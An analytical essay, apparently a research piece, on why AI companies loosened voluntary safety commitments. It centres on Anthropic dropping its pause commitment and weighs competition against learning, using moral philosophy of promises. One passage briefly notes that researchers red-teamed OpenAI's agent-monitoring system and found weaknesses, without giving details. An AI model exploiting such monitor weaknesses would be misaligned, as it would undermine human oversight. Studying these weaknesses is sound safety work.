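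Other sceptics have claimed credit for similar predictions. Commenters on thezvi's post argued over whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, had publicly called Anthropic's policy empty before 2026. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published work in 2024 making the different claim that tests can't prove a model is safe. One commenter recalled hearing him make the prediction in a conversation with Anthropic staff that year. Hermle and Leicht's prediction is better evidence because anyone can check its date and wording.

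### The case for learning and changed circumstances

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They write that the collective action problem "is real" and that they largely agree with Anthropic's justification. The loss of the promise to pause also troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

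This argument supports Anthropic's choice but doesn't establish why Anthropic made it, since a company can do the right thing for commercial reasons. Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Meta's revision six weeks later only partly fits that worry, since Meta loosened its rule for high-risk models but also added many new commitments.

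Anthropic's employees make a stronger claim about learning. In comments that thezvi quotes, Drake Thomas calls the original approach, in which precise thresholds triggered specific safeguards or else a halt, "a pretty bad way" to set safety policy. He thinks it led to the wrong priorities and distorted people's judgement. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn such commitments into law. Thomas thinks this failed partly because politics changed and uptake by other companies was limited, but also because sensible thresholds are difficult to write years in advance. He sees the discovery of that difficulty as a partial success of the experiment, because companies made it while the rules were still voluntary.

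His colleague Sam Bowman puts more weight on circumstances. He says Anthropic "misjudged what the environment would look like", and that it wrote version 3.0 to find out which firm commitments could still do some good. The AI researcher davidad, whose view Bowman partly endorsed, argued that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement. He no longer considers such an agreement plausible, so he thinks racing is now the right choice for safety as well as profit.

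It is hard to say whether this counts as learning or as pressure. If a pause was worthwhile only as a step towards an agreement, the reason for it disappeared when the agreement fell through, even for someone who cared nothing about revenue. But what changed was mostly how rivals and governments behaved. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider its decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic's critics point to the same circumstance but disagree with the company about what it justified.

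A commenter quoted by thezvi argued that AI developers help create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable, and criticised Dario Amodei for publicly disparaging the idea. If that criticism is fair, Anthropic was partly responsible for the lack of political will.

### Observers who name no driver

METR has published the standard comparison of safety frameworks, but the comparison doesn't try to explain why companies revise them. METR writes that policies may change as developers gain "a deeper understanding of AI risks", summarising what companies wrote in their policies about future updates. This isn't evidence that learning caused any particular revision.

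METR's president, Chris Painter, said of version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy that the company believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with its models' capabilities. He liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but feared that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Painter's explanation probably depends on both learning and competition. Anthropic learned that its tests were too slow, but it could have slowed model development until the tests caught up. Its fear of falling behind explains why it didn't.

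The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, publishes an AI Safety Index in which experts grade companies' safety practices. A grade can show that a company's practices are poor but not why, since the same practices would get the same grade whatever the company's motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, doesn't establish why companies change their safety policies either. According to Gallagher's account of its findings, the frameworks' effectiveness is still uncertain, and outsiders have done little to assess compliance.

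Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a third-party review published that summer, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The headline implies that the lack of outside enforcement was to blame. That lack explains how companies could loosen their rules, but not why they wanted to. A company that polices itself can change its rules because it has learned something or because it wants to meet a launch date.

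The table compares the observers' evidence. The last column asks whether they would have seen anything different if the main rival explanation were true.

| Observer | Driver named | Evidence used | Would it look different under the rival explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, The Midas Project | Competition to release models | Disputed releases; remarks by Kaplan and Karnofsky | Somewhat: a company that had learned a rule was wrong could have amended it before the release |
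| Hermle and Leicht | Investors' demand for profit | An argument about who pays for AI development | Not by itself: learning could also lead to loosening |
| thezvi | Competition, and reluctance to bear the cost of a promise | Earlier promises and what became of them | Slightly: staff could have promised sincerely and learned later |
| Williams and Freund, GovAI | A collective action problem; bad incentives under the old rule | Policy texts and Anthropic's explanations | Hardly: a company under commercial pressure could give the same explanations |
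| Thomas and Bowman, Anthropic | Faults in the old approach; a worse political environment | Experience inside the company | Hardly in public, though internal drafts might differ |
| Painter, METR | Safety methods lagging behind capabilities | Anthropic's view of its own position | Hardly: the lag would exist either way |
| AI Safety Index | None | Experts' grades | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None | A review of existing evidence | No |

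Gallagher has the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart, but most of it is about whether OpenAI, Google and xAI followed their rules rather than why anyone changed them. None of the observers tries to work out whether a company would have made the same change without competitive pressure.

### Were the old rules wrong, or only one-sided?

Hardly anyone in this debate now expects a voluntary policy to hold under strong pressure. Even early on, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an advocate who had helped refine the idea, said that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* proposed that companies rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and admit on the first page that they had made them unilaterally during a race.

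The remaining disagreement is about what was wrong with the old rules. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's requirements were sound and failed because they applied to Anthropic alone. Thomas thinks the approach itself was flawed. Bowman defends version 3.0 but seems closer to Gallagher, because he blames an environment that turned out worse than Anthropic expected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, is closer to Thomas. He called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

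Gallagher and Thomas may each be right about different clauses. Anthropic turned its commitment to protect against state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry, so it evidently still thinks the requirement makes sense if everyone follows it, which supports Gallagher's view. But Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, a practice that Williams and Freund report it had come to consider "overly rigid". This supports Thomas's view if it is too early to know what those safeguards should be, because legally requiring them of every company then wouldn't help.

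Karnofsky's case against the pause commitment gives some support to both of them, since he objected to its rigidity and to pausing while rivals continued.

### The observers' own positions

Each observer has some reason to prefer one explanation. The Midas Project wants an independent body to write safety standards, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for American companies under a federal regulator's supervision. Its case is stronger if companies loosen their rules under pressure than if they are honestly correcting early mistakes. The Midas Project also looks for changes and violations, so its cases are unlikely to include a company that quietly delays a launch to keep a commitment. Gallagher's article covers nothing after March 2026, so it omits the pauses of that summer and autumn.

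METR helped invent the policies it now studies. In *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, published in 2023 under its former name, it called them "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. METR has less to regret if the idea was sound and circumstances changed than if the idea was bad from the start.

METR also depends on AI companies for access. In October, it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. It also reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR would probably have kept these findings quiet if it needed to please the companies. It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it isn't short of money, but donors can't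 replace the access a company might withdraw.

Williams and Freund had to rely on Anthropic's published texts and explanations. They could judge the quality of the company's argument, but they couldn't check whether it had persuaded anyone who approved the policy. Thomas and Bowman know more about that, but they work for Anthropic and are defending it. thezvi draws heavily on social media posts, which overrepresent people with strong opinions, although he quotes defenders of version 3.0 at length.

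### Tests in late 2026

thezvi has made it unusually easy to check his view. He wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic would probably use the behaviour of its rivals as an excuse to go ahead with almost any model, however risky, if stopping would be costly. If it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong.

Anthropic's November pauses come closest so far to meeting that condition, though thezvi could reasonably answer that delaying a training run by about six weeks is not an extended pause. He will look right if Anthropic starts training in January with its safeguards still below its new standard. A longer delay while rivals keep training would be hard to reconcile with his prediction.

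Yudkowsky made a broader claim, which thezvi also quotes. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something expensive for safety later had backed out when the time came, with one partial exception. OpenAI has since offered a possible counterexample. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, the company's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a British parliamentary committee that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". He presented this as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. A company's policy chief would say that to legislators in any case, but OpenAI did give up the release. This counts against the view that companies never make such sacrifices, but less against Gallagher's claim, which describes a tendency.

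Some observers think stricter safety rules can also serve a company's commercial interests. Max von Thun, the European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many people at AI companies hold their views on safety sincerely. But he points out that the leading American companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that models anyone can download were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones.

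Von Thun's argument was about new laws, which could burden those rivals as well as the companies that ask for them. It applies less well to GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI lost the sales from its own model without burdening anyone else.

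## Does the motive matter when judging a weakened commitment?

Even if leaked minutes showed exactly why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, people would still argue about how to judge the change, partly because they would be answering different questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on | How much motive matters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new rule adequate? | What the models can do and which safeguards the rule secures | Little, if outsiders can check the safeguards |
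| Did the company wrong people who relied on the old rule? | What it led them to expect and whether it had good grounds to stop | Sometimes a lot, because a right to amend may cover some reasons and not others |
| Does its next promise deserve trust? | What it will do when keeping that promise becomes costly | A good deal, as evidence |

A commentator quoted by thezvi noticed that critics of version 3.0 tended to talk about duties and broken promises, while its defenders talked about consequences. Both groups could be right. Thezvi says that if pausing no longer makes sense, almost nobody thinks Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. But he thinks a company must still answer for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision.

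### The case for ignoring motive

Someone who thinks motive is irrelevant can argue as follows:

1. A safety framework exists to reduce the danger from AI models.
2. That danger depends on what the models can do and what safeguards surround them.
3. A selfish company can choose good safeguards, and a sincere one can choose bad ones.
4. So outsiders should judge a new rule by the safeguards it secures, whatever led the company to write it.

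If a company requires two people to approve access to model weights only because a big customer insisted, the requirement still stops thieves just as well. Rejecting it because the customer hadn't left the company a choice would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a claim because of where it came from.

Holden Karnofsky would like people to scrutinise revisions closely but judge them on their merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad.

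Some philosophers argue more generally that the intention behind an act does not settle whether it is permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a weapons factory near a children's hospital. It would be odd to tell him that it depends on what he intends, since he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. T. M. Scanlon likewise separates whether an act is permissible from what it reveals about the person who does it. On this view, an executive may vote for a sound safety rule even if his motive is to protect his bonus, though we may think less of him for it.

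The argument for ignoring motive is strongest when outsiders can see the safeguards for themselves. Usually they can't, and have to rely on the company's word that its controls work. It is then legitimate to ask whether the company has an interest in saying so, because its reliability is part of the evidence.

### The case for taking motive into account

Motive also matters more when a policy leaves more to judgement. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers make strong arguments for safety. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a committee worried about a launch date could accept an argument that a more cautious committee would reject, so the same text could provide different amounts of protection.

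Motive can also help predict the next revision. In an invented example, one company loosens a clause only when good research supports the change, which happens before one release in four. Another loosens it whenever it would delay a launch, which happens before one release in two. If each release is independent, the clause has a 42% chance of surviving the next three releases at the first company and about a 13% chance at the second.

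But a sincere motive is less reassuring than it sounds. The experiments on auditors and negotiators suggest that people under pressure can honestly reach convenient conclusions. An executive who sincerely believes that every inconvenient rule is mistaken may loosen as many rules as a cynic would. Proving that she was sincere would clear her of dishonesty, but it wouldn't make the next commitment any safer. To predict her behaviour, it's more useful to know whether she would have reached the same conclusion without the pressure.

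Reasons can also change what an act means to the people it affects. Suppose two friends cancel on a dinner host, one because her child is ill and the other because he got a better invitation. The host loses the evening either way, but can reasonably resent only the second friend. If a company loosened a rule on biological weapons just to keep a launch date, people could likewise resent how little weight it gave to their safety, even if the new rule turned out to be adequate.

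### When can someone back out of a promise?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes Scanlon's account of why promises bind. Roughly, you must do what you said you would if you deliberately led someone to expect it, knew they wanted that assurance, and aimed to give it, and you both understood all this. You are released if the other person consents or you have a "special justification".

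Anthropic's pause commitment fits much of this description. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It was clearly trying to reassure people. Anthropic also calls the policy "voluntary", but ordinary promises are voluntary too, and we must generally keep them once we've made them.

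It is harder to say who received the promise. Roth notes in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that the recipient of a promise has a special power to release the person who made it. The public has no simple way to do that. If nobody received the promise, Anthropic made only a resolution and could presumably change its mind. Thomas Hobbes thought a person could not be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release".

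Hobbes also thought that fear of the other side breaking its word could cancel an agreement only if the fear arose from something that happened after the agreement was made. His reason was that if a danger didn't stop you from making a promise, it shouldn't excuse you from keeping it. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic made its promise to the public, not to its rivals. But it suggests that the existence of competitors is a poor excuse, because Anthropic knew about them in 2023. The decline in support for regulation is a better excuse because it came later. Karnofsky says the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak when companies first adopted these policies.

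Riedener and Schwind offer another test in *The Point of Promises*. They argue that when people make promises, they also communicate a reason for doing what they promise, often without stating it. Suppose Alice tells Brandon she'll be at the pub at eight, and they both understand that this is so they can have a drink together. Alice also secretly hopes to meet the bartender. She still has to go if the bartender stays at home, but not if a curfew makes it impossible to have the drink.

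On this account, Anthropic's obligation would lapse if the reason it gave the public for pausing disappeared, even if its executives were also glad to be free of the obligation for commercial reasons. Riedener and Schwind add that people who disagree about the communicated reason will tend to disagree about whether the promise still holds. The dispute over version 3.0 fits this pattern. Karnofsky mainly wanted these policies to push companies to build safeguards, to provide a model for regulation and to improve public understanding of the risks, and he says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

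Many critics thought the point of Anthropic's safety policy was that the company wouldn't build what it couldn't make safe. Anthropic's public description partly supports this reading. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the policy, compared it to the testing of cars and aircraft, where the aim is to show that a product is safe before selling it.

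Even if the reason for a promise still holds, a stronger reason may outweigh it. Liberman (2020) notes that philosophers widely accept that promises create only pro tanto obligations, which other considerations can override. So Anthropic could have been right to drop its commitment to pause and still owe something to the people it let down.

### Did the right to revise cancel the promise?

Anthropic never said its policy was permanent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so because of its rivals. So a careful reader could not have expected every clause to remain.

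A promise can still be binding even if the person who made it has a right to revise it. Suppose a landlord promises not to raise the rent for a year unless the building needs urgent repairs. Her tenants can complain that she broke her word if she raises the rent to pay for a holiday, but not if she raises it to fix a burst boiler.

Motive could therefore affect whether Anthropic wronged anyone. In version 2.2, Anthropic attributed its updates to what it was learning about risks and safeguards. It justified the exception for reckless rivals by arguing that the exception would add little to the overall danger. Neither explanation covers a revision to protect revenue. If Anthropic dropped the pause for commercial reasons, it used its right to revise for a purpose it hadn't told the public about. If it acted on lessons learned or on the safety argument about rivals, its reason was at least of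 a kind it had mentioned.

Anthropic could reply that it reserved a general right to amend the policy and that the uses it listed were only examples. The wording allows this reading. Anthropic employee Drake Thomas concedes that no version of the policy was particularly clear about what a "commitment" was or how it fitted into a document the company expected to amend. However, Anthropic wrote the document and benefited from the stronger reading. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule seems fair here.

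Some critics also complain that employees gave them firmer assurances in private. An employee who says the company can't back out of its policy is describing that policy, and usually has no authority to make a new promise for the company. But if the description was wrong, it may have misled people who relied on it when making decisions. On Scanlon's view, breaking a promise is wrong for much the same reason as misleading someone, so it may not matter much whether these assurances count as promises.

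### What does a company owe people who relied on it?

Scanlon and Thomson would disagree about who has a complaint. Scanlon thinks breaking an assurance can be wrong even if the person who was given it loses nothing else. Thomson sees a promise as an invitation to rely on it, and thinks breaking it wrongs only someone who suffers a loss. A newspaper reader who merely felt reassured by Anthropic's policy would have a complaint on Scanlon's account but not on Thomson's. A researcher who turned down another job because of the policy could have a complaint on both accounts.

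Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose exchange with Thomas appears in thezvi's post, claims that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. He also says they used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepts that the policy played some role in recruitment but doubts that it held back regulation, since the aim had been to encourage regulation.

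If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the policy helped to delay regulation, the people who lost most may never have read the policy. An apology to Anthropic's critics wouldn't do much for those people. Supporting the kind of regulation that was delayed would come closer to repairing the damage.

A company should at least warn people early. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. But in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for a new approach, Anthropic still wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky thought the goals associated with the higher safety levels were nowhere near achievable.

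The sentence may have referred only to ASL-3, since Anthropic had not yet specified the safeguards for ASL-4. Karnofsky's view was also not yet company policy, and thezvi says the board approved the change only "very recently" before its release. But someone who joined Anthropic in the summer of 2025 because of its promise to pause would probably have wanted to know that colleagues were already discussing whether to drop it.

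Companies often offer something else in place of a broken commitment. Riedener and Schwind think a substitute can sometimes count as keeping the promise. If Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd, she can generally wear an equally visible yellow coat instead, as long as she tells him in time. But if Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub, she can't send him some records instead, even if they would also improve his week. Her company and the records are different kinds of benefit, and Brandon could reasonably prefer either one.

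The stopgaps in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy are a little like the yellow coat. They were meant to give the same assurance as the pause, but Anthropic didn't tell readers that they were replacing it. The Risk Reports in version 3.0 are more like the records. Publishing them doesn't keep the old promise, because information about a danger is a different benefit from a promise to stop.

A broken promise can also leave a duty to do the next best thing. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, a father promises his children not to smoke, then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He owes them an apology, but he still has to avoid smoking from then on. Similarly, if the public still had reason to want Anthropic to pause in some situations, dropping the formal commitment didn't free the company to ignore those situations.

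### The same edit for two different reasons

Two hypothetical developers, Ash and Birch, have equally capable models and test them every three months. Both change the interval to six months, using the same words. Ash makes the change after a sound study finds that longer, less frequent rounds of testing catch more of a model's dangerous abilities. Birch makes it because the next round would delay a launch.

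A regulator should judge both rules by the same evidence. Ash's study is a reason to think that six months is a good interval, and it would be just as good a reason if Birch had carried out the study and ignored it. If the study also applies to Birch's models, Birch's rule is as adequate as Ash's. If it doesn't, the regulator should ask Birch for its own evidence.

Punishing Birch for its motive alone would be a mistake, because motive is hard to prove and other companies would learn to hide theirs by commissioning a study after they had decided. But a regulator with few inspectors could reasonably visit Birch first, since it is more likely to cut corners elsewhere.

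A customer buying access to a model for a month has little reason to prefer Ash, because the two products are equally well tested today. The choice matters more for a hospital that will depend on the developer for five years and would find it hard to switch. The hospital could rely less on Birch's good intentions by writing into the contract a testing schedule, or a right to leave if Birch loosens its policy.

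A prospective employee who wants to make AI safer has more reason to care about motive. She may spend years helping a company build models, and she can't check their safeguards before she joins. Other things being equal, she should prefer Ash. But she should also ask whether Ash studies lax rules as readily as burdensome ones, and what it would have done if the study had supported testing every three months.

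### Can better procedures make motive less important?

Outsiders rarely learn why a company changed its policy, so it may be better to make revisions safer whatever the reason. A developer could announce each proposed weakening, invite comments, and let an independent body approve or reject it. These steps would also come closer to giving the public a chance to consent.

Anthropic changed its rule on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If it had been required to give thirty days' notice before weakening a commitment, it would have had to meet the old standard at the release or delay the release by 22 days. The requirement would have prevented a last-minute change without anyone having to prove a bad motive. California's thirty-day deadline for publishing a revised framework doesn't prevent such changes, because the thirty days start after the change is made.

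One objection is that this also delays good corrections. If Anthropic was right about insiders, it might have spent three weeks meeting a standard that did little for safety. Karnofsky considered version 3.0 urgent and wished the company had adopted it much faster. He wants some friction in the process, but at least somewhat less than that revision faced.

Requiring notice would cause less delay if developers could tighten their rules immediately and had to give notice only when they loosened them. OpenAI could then have introduced its stricter safeguards after the Hugging Face breach without waiting. This wouldn't settle every case, since some changes tighten one rule and loosen another. A developer could also have an emergency procedure for changing a rule that turns out to be dangerous. An outside body would have to approve the change, which would expire after a few weeks unless it went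 through the normal process.

Outside approval helps only if the outsiders are independent and able to refuse. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but it doesn't need the Trust's permission. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust* doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. The regular briefings that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 may help the Trust ask better questions, but its new powers over the review of Risk Reports wouldn't let it block policy changes.

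Strict procedures for amending commitments could also discourage companies from making ambitious ones. If a precise rule takes months to amend, a company may write a vague one that it never has to change. Regulators could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of detail, but they would then have to decide which details companies should specify in advance.

A company that controls its own amendment procedure could promise thirty days' notice of changes, then remove that promise the day before a launch. To prevent this, it would have to give someone else the power to enforce the notice period, for example through a contract or a law.
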